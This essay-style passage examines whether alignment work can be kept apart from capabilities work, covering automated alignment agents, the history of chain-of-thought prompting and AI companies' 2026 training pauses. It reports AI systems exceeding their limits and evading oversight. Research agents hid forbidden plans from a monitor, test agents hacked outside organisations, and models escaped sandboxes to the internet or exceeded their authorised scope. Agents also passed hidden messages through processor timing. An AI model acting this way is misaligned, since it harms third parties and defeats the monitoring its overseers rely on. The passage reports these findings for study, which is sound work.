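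One result from Wang and colleagues supports the idea that safety can be measured separately from capability. Models that refused harmful tasks in one benchmark also tended to resist jailbreaks in another, and the correlation was +0.72 after they adjusted for the models' knowledge. The sample was only 19 models and the uncertainty is wide, but willingness to help with harmful tasks seems to be a real trait that greater knowledge doesn't explain. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, likewise describes capability and safety as only partly correlated, and reports that safety training reduced vulnerability more than greater capability alone would predict.

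The largest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on whether general "safety" is a single property. It tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Capability benchmarks tended to rank models alike even when they were supposed to measure different skills, which helps to justify a single capabilities score. But safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often disagreed. The study also confirmed the problem with BBQ, which companies often report as their only measure of bias. BBQ's accuracy score followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. If two tests of the same safety property rank models differently, a researcher can improve a model's score on one of them and truthfully report a better safety-capabilities ratio without anyone knowing what has become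 safer.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities is useful for choosing a research topic but too unclear to organise a society around. If alignment researchers had to show that their work had no capabilities externalities, he wrote, "they'd never get anything done". He compared this to making renewable energy researchers prove that their work emits no carbon.

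This is a fair objection to the strictest norm, but Hendrycks and Mazeika ask only that researchers measure the by-product and keep it small where they can. Ngo's comparison suggests how this could work, since an engineer can estimate the carbon that goes into a wind turbine and the carbon it will save. The effects of an idea are harder to measure because, unlike carbon, they have no agreed unit.

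In a separate essay, Ngo argued that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems reasonably well but research badly. Important discoveries tend to affect several fields, often unexpectedly, as when Darwin's study of barnacles and finches helped explain all of life. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard the problem is. Most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work in the relevant sense, because it improves narrow applications.

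Ngo proposed looking for two qualities instead. The first is attention to the worst case, because ordinary research improves average performance, while a dangerous AI might misbehave rarely and only when it expects to get away with it. The second is a scientific approach, especially trying to understand what a model is thinking rather than only describing what it does. Ren and colleagues' results fit the first quality fairly well. Scores on jailbreak tests, where somebody searches for a way to make the model fail, had low or negative correlations with capability, while scores on fixed sets of tricky questions mostly had high ones.

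One commenter preferred to define alignment research by the researcher's goal, as work done mainly to make AI aligned. Ngo answered that this definition would include a team that trains a frontier model in order to study it. Readers would also have to investigate an author's private motives before classifying a paper, and funders would favour people who say the right things. The commenter replied that people usually state their motives openly, and that researchers can judge their own motives much more easily than the long-term effects of their work. That is true, but everyone in these disputes already claims to have good motives.

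### Alignment methods that also improve performance

AE Studio, which had surveyed alignment researchers about these questions, went further and argued that it can be an advantage for safety work to increase capability as a by-product. Making a model safer usually reduces its performance somewhat, which is called an alignment tax. AE Studio hoped for a "negative alignment tax", meaning a method that makes a model both safer and more useful. It expected competition to push companies towards more capable AI whatever anyone did, so it preferred a safety method that companies would need in order to compete over one that has no effect on performance.

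Its main example was RLHF, which companies adopted because it made their products better. It also mentioned rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, not only the final answer, and its own interest in building AI with something like human empathy, which remains speculative.

Commenters doubted that RLHF has a negative alignment tax. A company could use the same method to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, and would probably get an even more useful model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore still makes it less useful. Another commenter pointed out that even if a method makes today's models more useful, a safe superintelligence may remain harder to build than a dangerous one. AE Studio agreed, which makes its argument much more modest. Companies will adopt a profitable method without being persuaded, but they can also drop the parts that don't add to profit.

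### AI systems that do alignment research

Alignment is hardest to separate from capability when an AI does the research itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) observed that frontier models were already contributing to the development of their successors, and asked whether they could help alignment researchers in the same way. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias in other models with little human involvement.

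The most ambitious test came in August 2026 from Anthropic's fellows programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing benchmarks can measure:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty;
- giving in to jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing;
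- power seeking and reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- social bias and violations of privacy.

For each one, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it. A monitor then checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see each other's results and kept going for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or to train on the benchmarks.

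A method's progress on each of three to five benchmarks was measured as the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another scores 40 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't win by improving on only one.

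According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. These researchers had up to eight hours and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

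Chen and colleagues say that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it did, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, learned from each result and reported the best. The highest of 150 noisy scores will be partly luck. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 per cent on average, but Anthropic also says that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The study shows that the agents can search quickly and cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the human researchers, but not that they are better researchers than people who have the same chance to experiment.

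Anthropic also says that the agents found these fixes without degrading capabilities, which overstates the evidence. The check rejected a method only if a model did clearly worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, and the samples were so small that a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

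In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Both figures come from an automated audit on which Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve its results, so they probably make its method look better than it is.

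#### The same skill applied to capabilities

The methods these agents found meet the standard that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed, since they raised safety scores and did little to raise general capability. But that standard applies only to the methods, not to the agent that found them. An agent that reads papers, proposes a training method, runs it and learns from the score can do the same with any score. The software, which Anthropic has released publicly, already measures arithmetic and knowledge to check for damage, so somebody could ask the agents to raise those scores instead. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) made the same connection between the study and capability research.

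The agents may be more useful for capabilities work. A program can check immediately whether a model has solved a mathematics problem, but a serious alignment failure might appear only after an AI has worked alone for days. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that automated alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. Under a strict version of the norm, people who want to reduce the danger should not build such agents. But AI companies will build them anyway to speed up their own research, and safety researchers who refuse to use them will fall further behind.

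#### Relying on automated researchers

Critics worry most about work that nobody can score. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and others, who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgement will not notice its errors. Chen's team chose its ten failures partly to avoid this problem. A check of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. Most involved agents rerunning the same training, hoping for a lucky score, but in a few, agents tried to disguise forbidden plans from the monitor. None of these became a reported result. The agents often wrote their intentions in plain language, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

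Ngo is more hopeful about checking AI's work. He expects a real breakthrough in alignment to be fairly simple and easy to recognise, like a new theory in physics that makes precise predictions, and thinks people could verify it even if an AI discovered it. Having AI do this work would also help with Soares's worry about time, because a machine might get through his 25-year blocks of serial thinking much faster than a person. But the August study didn't test this kind of work, because its agents mostly refined methods already popular in the literature. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same published technique.

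## Chain-of-thought prompting, and whether keeping an idea quiet buys time

People who keep an idea private to delay AI can rarely find out whether it worked. Chain-of-thought prompting comes close to a natural experiment, because players of a computer game found it about eighteen months before a research paper made it famous. In early 2023 Conjecture, the start-up with the secrecy policy, argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that this gap had "drastically slowed down progress".

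### How the technique works

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the sample question in the prompt came with only an answer, but when the sample answer showed its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The team did no extra training and used just eight worked examples in the prompt for most of the arithmetic tests.

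Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, went from about 18 per cent to more than 55 per cent, a record at the time. On one-step problems, scores improved very little or dropped. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing, and most of those under 10 billion did worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

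In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern explains the gains from chain-of-thought prompting with a toy model. If a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, it gets the whole problem right with probability *p*ⁿ. Writing the steps down makes each one easier, which raises *p*. With five steps, raising *p* from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of a correct answer from 59 to 95 per cent.

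Researchers still disagree about how much the written steps contribute. Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots before its answer, and it did no better than when it answered directly. They concluded that the words mattered, not just the extra computation. But Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2024 New York University study in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. It also reports that another group replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones without hurting its performance on a formal reasoning task.

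Chain of thought began as a prompting technique but is now also used in training. According to Gwern, training on written-out reasoning had become standard by 2023 and had produced large gains. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before they answer.

### From AI Dungeon to Google

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which a language model writes the story. In 2020 its best setting ran on GPT-3, which got most simple multiplication problems wrong. That year, players and early users of OpenAI's own service found that GPT-3 could often solve such problems if a character in the story worked through them step by step. Gwern dates the discovery to July.

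Wei and colleagues published the idea in January 2022, eighteen months after Gwern's date, whereas Conjecture wrote that it took "a few years" to spread beyond a small circle. Other researchers had published closely related methods in the meantime. In 2021, one group trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", and another trained GPT-3 on worked solutions to word problems. A third group had trained a model to explain its arithmetic in words in 2017, before GPT-3 existed.

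The idea was not secret either. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a LessWrong post from the early days of GPT-3, described how to use AI Dungeon to break a task into parts. Its author got GPT-3 to propose a way of adding up a list, then had separate copies of GPT-3 carry out the parts. The author called the idea unoriginal and thought anyone patient could reproduce the result in an hour, though one reader tried and failed.

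Conjecture said it had heard from several sources that the idea "was kept from spreading", and cited Reddit comments by Gwern. In his own history, Gwern writes that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely and that he highlighted it on his website. So this is mainly a case of researchers overlooking a public idea. It can show how obscurity affects progress, but it offers little evidence about whether people can keep a secret.

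### Shah's demand for evidence

Shah asked Conjecture why it believed the gap had slowed progress "drastically". Christiano doubted that it had slowed progress at all. He thought chain of thought became popular when models became good enough to use it. He also thought AI companies had discussed it many times internally, since it is an obvious thing to try on mathematics problems. He estimated that the delay had almost no effect on timelines. He questioned whether the technique had produced a big gain, since as far as he knew ChatGPT did not depend on it.

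Conjecture answered that many groups had begun to fine-tune models on chains of thought once the idea was public, and gave PaLM as an example, though Wei and colleagues got their PaLM results by prompting alone. Conjecture also said the technique made models more impressive to outsiders and more useful to customers, which brought in attention and money. Christiano had already said that if the delay had any effect, it must have come almost entirely from slowing investment. Both sides therefore pointed to investment, but neither had figures for how much money chain of thought attracted in 2022.

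Later reasoning models make Christiano's question about the big gain look dated, but they don't prove Conjecture right. The eighteen-month gap delayed those models only if someone would otherwise have used the time to start building them sooner. In 2020 very few models were big enough to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, and OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure the gain from a technique by how much more computing a developer would need for training to get the same improvement. For chain of thought on GSM8K, the figure was about nine times as much, because the technique helped a 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did. But each answer could take up to ten times as much computing. Gains were smaller on some other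 tests and on more recent models.

If companies doubled their training compute every six months, a ninefold increase would take about nineteen months. On the kinds of problem where the technique helps most, they would need that long to match it by spending alone. But the field recovered all of the missed progress as soon as researchers adopted the technique. If an idea multiplies capability by the same amount whenever people learn it, capability from 2022 onwards is the same whether they learn it in 2020 or 2022. Learning it later delays AGI only if people would have used the extra time to build on the idea or to raise more money.

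### A jump in level or a faster rate

Conjecture's more general argument was that small gains compound. Its post graphed two rising curves, one of which started slightly higher and reached a lethal level of AI much sooner. Shah pointed out that the "small" increase on the graph was as much progress as everyone else would make in a third to a half of the time remaining. He asked Conjecture to write down equations and put in numbers. Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that compounding exists, and that more equations would not be a good use of its time because nobody understands progress well enough.

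Shah's own equation was the simplest one for exponential growth, in which *C* is capability and *k* is a constant:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

If capability doubles every year, *k* is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Now suppose that somebody's discovery raises capability by 1 per cent overnight. The field would have made that gain anyway in

ln(1.01) / ln(2) = 0.0144 years

or about five days. From then on, the field is always five days ahead of where it would have been. The absolute gap between the two curves keeps growing, which is what makes the graph look alarming, but the gap in time stays the same.

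The discovery could instead make the field grow faster. If it permanently raises *k* by 1 per cent, a milestone ten years away arrives after 10/1.01 years, or 36 days sooner.

| Time until the milestone | Saved by a 1% jump in level | Saved by a 1% faster growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 days | 4 days |
| 5 years | 5 days | 18 days |
| 10 years | 5 days | 36 days |
| 20 years | 5 days | 72 days |

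One commenter thought that Conjecture's claim might hold if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with capability. Shah's rule still holds in that case, because whenever growth depends only on the present level of capability, a one-off gain saves exactly the time the field would have needed to make it. If the field is growing by 10 per cent a year, a 1 per cent jump saves about 36 days. Once growth reaches 100 per cent a year, the same jump saves about four. Under hyperbolic growth, an early gain therefore saves more days than a later one of the same size, because the field was moving more slowly when it came. This is probably the best case for Conjecture's worry about early progress.

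Conjecture also gave an example in which a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment today, which grows at 20 per cent a year and adds over $12 billion after ten years. But the field's other spending grows too. If that was already $50 billion and grows at the same rate, it reaches about $310 billion after ten years, and the discovery still adds only 4 per cent, as it did at the start. Spending would have grown by 4 per cent in about eleven weeks anyway, so the discovery moves the schedule forward by about eleven weeks. Shah asked why a discovery made later should still attract only $2 billion, since a bigger field would presumably respond with more money.

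So the argument about compounding depends on whether a contribution raises the level of capability or its growth rate. A better prompt raises the level, while a demonstration that persuades companies to increase their spending faster every year, or talented people to enter the field and train others, could raise the growth rate. Conjecture needed evidence that chain of thought affected the growth rate and didn't offer any. ChatGPT is a much more plausible example, and Habryka's estimate of its effect was high because he thought it had started a race.

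A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, described preliminary data on past advances in AI and other technologies. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of later progress. That counts against rate effects, but the commenter warned that the dataset was small and that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. AI Impacts had also considered a third possibility, in which progress follows an underlying trend that depends only on the date, so no single advance changes when later milestones arrive.

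### Whether slower progress now means a jump later

An overhang is a gap between what existing AI could do and what people have got it to do so far. GPT-3 had one for eighteen months. Christiano argued that leaving an overhang in place slows progress now but makes it faster and more abrupt later, when people discover what they have been missing. (Critics of company pauses make a similar argument.) Conjecture replied that closing an overhang just means discovering capabilities sooner. It compared each advance to rolling a die for catastrophe, with the odds getting worse every time, and thought that extracting everything possible from current models was reckless. Shah thought this missed the point, since Christiano accepted this drawback and was pointing out a benefit to weigh against it.

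Christiano guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring AGI forward by only half a year. Hardware, trained people and new products take time to arrive, however impressive the models are. In that case the world loses one year from the early period, when AI is weak, and gains half a year in the late period, when AI is nearly dangerous. He thought late years are worth more, because safety researchers can study the systems that matter and governments are paying attention. If a late year is worth twice as much as an early one, the gain equals the loss.

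More generally, if a year's acceleration now brings AGI forward by *s* years, the gain and loss balance when a late year is worth 1/(1 − *s*) early ones. That is 1.25 early years if *s* is 0.2, and ten if *s* is 0.9. Christiano thought that most current safety work was worth less than a tenth of the same work done close to a catastrophe, though he expected the average difference to be smaller. Even so, he thought faster progress had probably been harmful since about the time of GPT-3. Conjecture put the turning point at GPT-2. Neither *s* nor the value of a late year comes from data, and the AI Impacts figures, which may be weak evidence, don't show large advances slowing later progress. Someone who accepts Soares's account of serial research would also value early years more highly than Christiano does.

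A commenter who had joined OpenAI gave two conditions under which closing an overhang is clearly good: people must be almost certain to close it eventually, and closing it early must have no effect on capabilities after that point. The second condition requires that nobody invests more because of the impressive results, that nobody gains new insights from the extra time with better models, and that the overhang isn't the only thing preventing AGI. The commenter imagined a button that completes half of the remaining capabilities research at once and then stops capabilities research until the original schedule catches up. Pressing it would give safety researchers years with advanced models, and no time would be lost.

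Chain of thought easily meets the first condition, since so many people found it. It probably fails the second, because better results on mathematics interested investors and researchers, although nobody knows how much. The commenter concluded that people who are unsure about these conditions should leave an overhang alone, and that the benefit of closing one is usually much smaller than the harm. Shah asked for an argument for that, and the reply mainly repeated Conjecture's warning about money and prestige. The warning is a good reason to examine such proposals carefully, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

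The gap was also bad for safety. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the software designer Andy Matuschak notes that Wei and colleagues' paper appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so people learned only long afterwards that GPT-3 was far more capable than they had thought. He takes this to suggest that developers may not be able to evaluate a model reliably before they release it. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers add protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous, in case somebody later finds a cheap way to improve it. The buffer has to be wider if people who know how to improve the model keep their methods to themselves.

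The spread of the technique also helped alignment researchers. Wei and colleagues pointed out that written steps let people see how a model may have reached its answer and where it went wrong. Monitors that read an AI's reasoning for signs of cheating depend on these steps, though experiments reported in Quanta Magazine suggest that the steps may not reflect what the model is doing.

### Silence when others are searching

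Chain-of-thought prompting is a good example of independent rediscovery. Gwern lists those who found it: AI Dungeon players in 2020, the open-source group EleutherAI, and then several academic teams, who each gave it a different name. The players weren't trying to advance AI. If they had all kept quiet, the researchers working on scratchpads and word problems would probably still have reached the idea about when they did, since they don't appear to have got it from AI Dungeon.

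A person who has an idea and stays silent delays it until someone else publishes it. Suppose each research group would take ten years on average to find the idea, and is equally likely to find it in any month. With ten other groups searching, the average wait is one year. With a hundred, it is about five weeks. If twenty of the hundred would also keep the idea to themselves, the wait rises to only six and a half weeks. This example assumes that the groups search independently. Real groups read the same papers and get access to better models at the same time, so several are likely to find an idea at once, and the wait may be even shorter.

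Conjecture reasonably replied that a field searches efficiently only under heavy competition, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and the market put little pressure on them. An idea that seems obvious to one person may therefore go unused for longer than that person expects, as chain of thought did. But many more people work on language models now than before ChatGPT, so an equally simple idea would probably be picked up sooner.

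One example can't show how often rediscovery happens. People know that several groups found chain of thought because all of them wrote about it, whereas an idea that one person found and kept secret would leave no record. Chain of thought is also unusually easy to discover by accident, since anyone who could type a question into GPT-3 could try it. Its history supports Nanda's advice to newcomers better than it supports a general rule about publishing, because the technique became popular only when a Google paper reported record scores with large models, even though a public post had already explained how to get GPT-3 to work in steps.

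An idea that few others are looking for could stay secret much longer. Conjecture thought that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had pushed the field toward ever larger general-purpose language models, and that AI could have developed differently. If that is right, keeping quiet about the first strong evidence for scaling might have gained far more time than keeping quiet about a prompt. MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent may be another example. But anyone deciding whether to keep an idea quiet has to guess how many others are searching for it, and the players of AI Dungeon could hardly have known that researchers at Google would soon want the same trick.

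## Withheld releases and pauses by AI developers

An AI Dungeon player who kept a prompting trick secret could hardly have slowed AI progress. A company that stops training one of the world's most capable models would probably slow it more, because few others have the money and chips to take its place. Developers have held models back since at least 2019, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped part of their work.

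### Models held back before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce fake news and spam on a large scale. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a copy of the same size in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

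Even earlier, in June 2019, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later became chief executive of Conjecture, announced that he had trained his own copy and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI and others he decided not to, partly to support a norm of caution. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, so he withheld very little. Even if it had been as good, Gokaslan and Cohen's release would have undone the effect of his decision within about two months.

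Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, reportedly because Amodei was afraid of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that Claude was no longer so far ahead of what the public could use. If Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did, withholding it postponed the boom by about half a year at most. It would have delayed AGI by less than that, since research continued in the meantime.

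Soares has praised DeepMind for avoiding publicity. DeepMind also had a chatbot in 2022, Sparrow, that it described in a paper but did not release. So at least two leading companies held back a chatbot that year, and one competitor's decision to release its own was enough to undo whatever they had gained.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company rolled back this promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant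 lead over its competitors.

This is the argument that "somebody else would do it anyway", and it's stronger for a company than for an engineer, since Anthropic's competitors can build similar models. But the promise to pause depends on Anthropic having a significant lead, and Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, Anthropic would almost never have to pause, least of all in a close race, when it would be most tempted to cut corners.

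### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research environments where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was still developing, might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

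On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research environments from the internet and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

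OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring will continue after the pause, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much computing as running it. If the company's supply of computing is fixed, that leaves about a sixth less for the work being monitored, which could eventually slow the company more than the two-week pause did.

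OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests, models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests with its safeguards turned off, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI attributed Astra's better behaviour to several long-running alignment projects, so there's no way to tell how much the pause contributed.

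Despite the improvement, there was another escape on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and using them internally with tools. Eight days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI researchers had voiced the safety concerns.

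The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded, and according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, they found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. In an experiment described in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, agents that were supposed to be isolated passed each other information through tiny differences in processor timing. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages.

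These repairs were a real gain for 11 days' work, but outsiders could not confirm all of them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found weaknesses during a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

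### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during security tests. On 31 August the company disclosed that it had halted its external hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier.

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that make its models harder to steal.

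| Company | What it stopped | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack, and evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic | External hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments, disclosed 31 August | Break-ins at three organisations during tests |
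| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model's escape to the internet |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date, reported 28 September | Internal tests in which it exceeded its authorised scope |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November until at least January | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

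Companies made these decisions, so they aren't examples of individuals withdrawing from the field. OpenAI stopped because its models had attacked somebody, escaped or done badly in a test, and a company unaware of the norm against advancing capabilities might have done the same. Anthropic's November delay is closer to the norm, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, but he rejects the norm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that around 2016 he faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company could set an example for the others.

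The November delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it went public. Many things affect a single day's trading, but investors evidently did not think waiting six weeks would ruin the company.

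### What the progress figures can show

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a Capabilities Index. OpenAI's best model scored 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So by this measure, AI kept improving at about its usual speed through the first of OpenAI's pauses.

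That doesn't rule out an effect from the pause, because the effect would be too small to see. At 15 points a year, the frontier rises about 0.6 points in two weeks and 0.45 points in 11 days. The score for a single model, o1, differs by 0.4 points between two editions of Epoch's own tables (142.3 and 142.7). Even a six-week delay that stopped all progress would leave the frontier only about 1.7 points lower.

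The timing is also a problem. The index changes only when somebody tests a new model, and OpenAI had done much of Astra's training before the August pause began. The September pause came after Astra's release, so it can't have affected the September score. A pause at one company may not affect the index if a competitor releases the next leading model. Nobody knows what score Astra would have reached, or when, if OpenAI had never paused.

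A six-week delay offsets only a small part of the recent speedup in Anthropic's research. After examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic kept up that speed for a year but lost six weeks completely, it would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as in about 92 weeks at the old speed.

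METR's estimate may be compatible with Epoch's steady trend, although the two seem to conflict. The estimate covers one company's work on one kind of task, and a speed-up inside a company takes time to appear in released models. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, which is too recent to check with an index that ends in September.

A recurring delay could matter more than a single pause. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every four months and can make no progress on the next one until it can use the last. A two-week wait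 would make each cycle about 11 per cent longer and slow progress by about 10 per cent for as long as the rule lasts. The real effect will be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the older model while they wait.

Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months. This suggests how long the leading companies could pause before these models caught up. But some of their developers train them on the outputs of closed models, and many copy published methods, so they might also slow down if the leading companies paused.

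### Why rivals might stop too

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people too easily accept the usual objection to pausing, that less careful competitors will do the work instead. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she argues that economic pressure to develop technologies is weaker than it looks. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affects bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn this into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also lists technologies that societies have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, such as human cloning.

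Grace compares an ordinary arms race to a race to build something that might kill both sides. In the ordinary race, a player gives up one unit to build weapons, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In her AI version, building might also destroy everything, and then both players lose their ten units, whoever was ahead. The table gives one player's average result.

| Who builds | No chance of disaster | 50% chance | Certain disaster |
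|---|---|---|---|
| Only you | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only your rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building is the better choice whatever your rival does if there is no chance of disaster, and never the better choice if disaster is certain. If the chance is 50 per cent, the best choice is to do what your rival does. Building is better if they build (−6 rather than −10), and holding back is better if they hold back (0 rather than −1).

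The same numbers can be used with any probability of disaster, *p*. If your rival builds, building gets you −1 − 10*p* and holding back gets you −10, so holding back is better only if *p* is above 90 per cent. If your rival holds back, building gets you 9 − 20*p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above 45 per cent. Whatever *p* is, you both do worse if you both build than if neither of you does.

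So in this game hardly anyone should stop alone. If the danger is between 45 and 90 per cent, two players who trust each other can both stop without a contract. Below 45 per cent, both would still gain from stopping, but each is tempted to cheat, so they need someone to enforce an agreement. Few people who run AI companies would put the danger as high as 45 per cent, which makes the game a better argument for regulation than for voluntary pauses.

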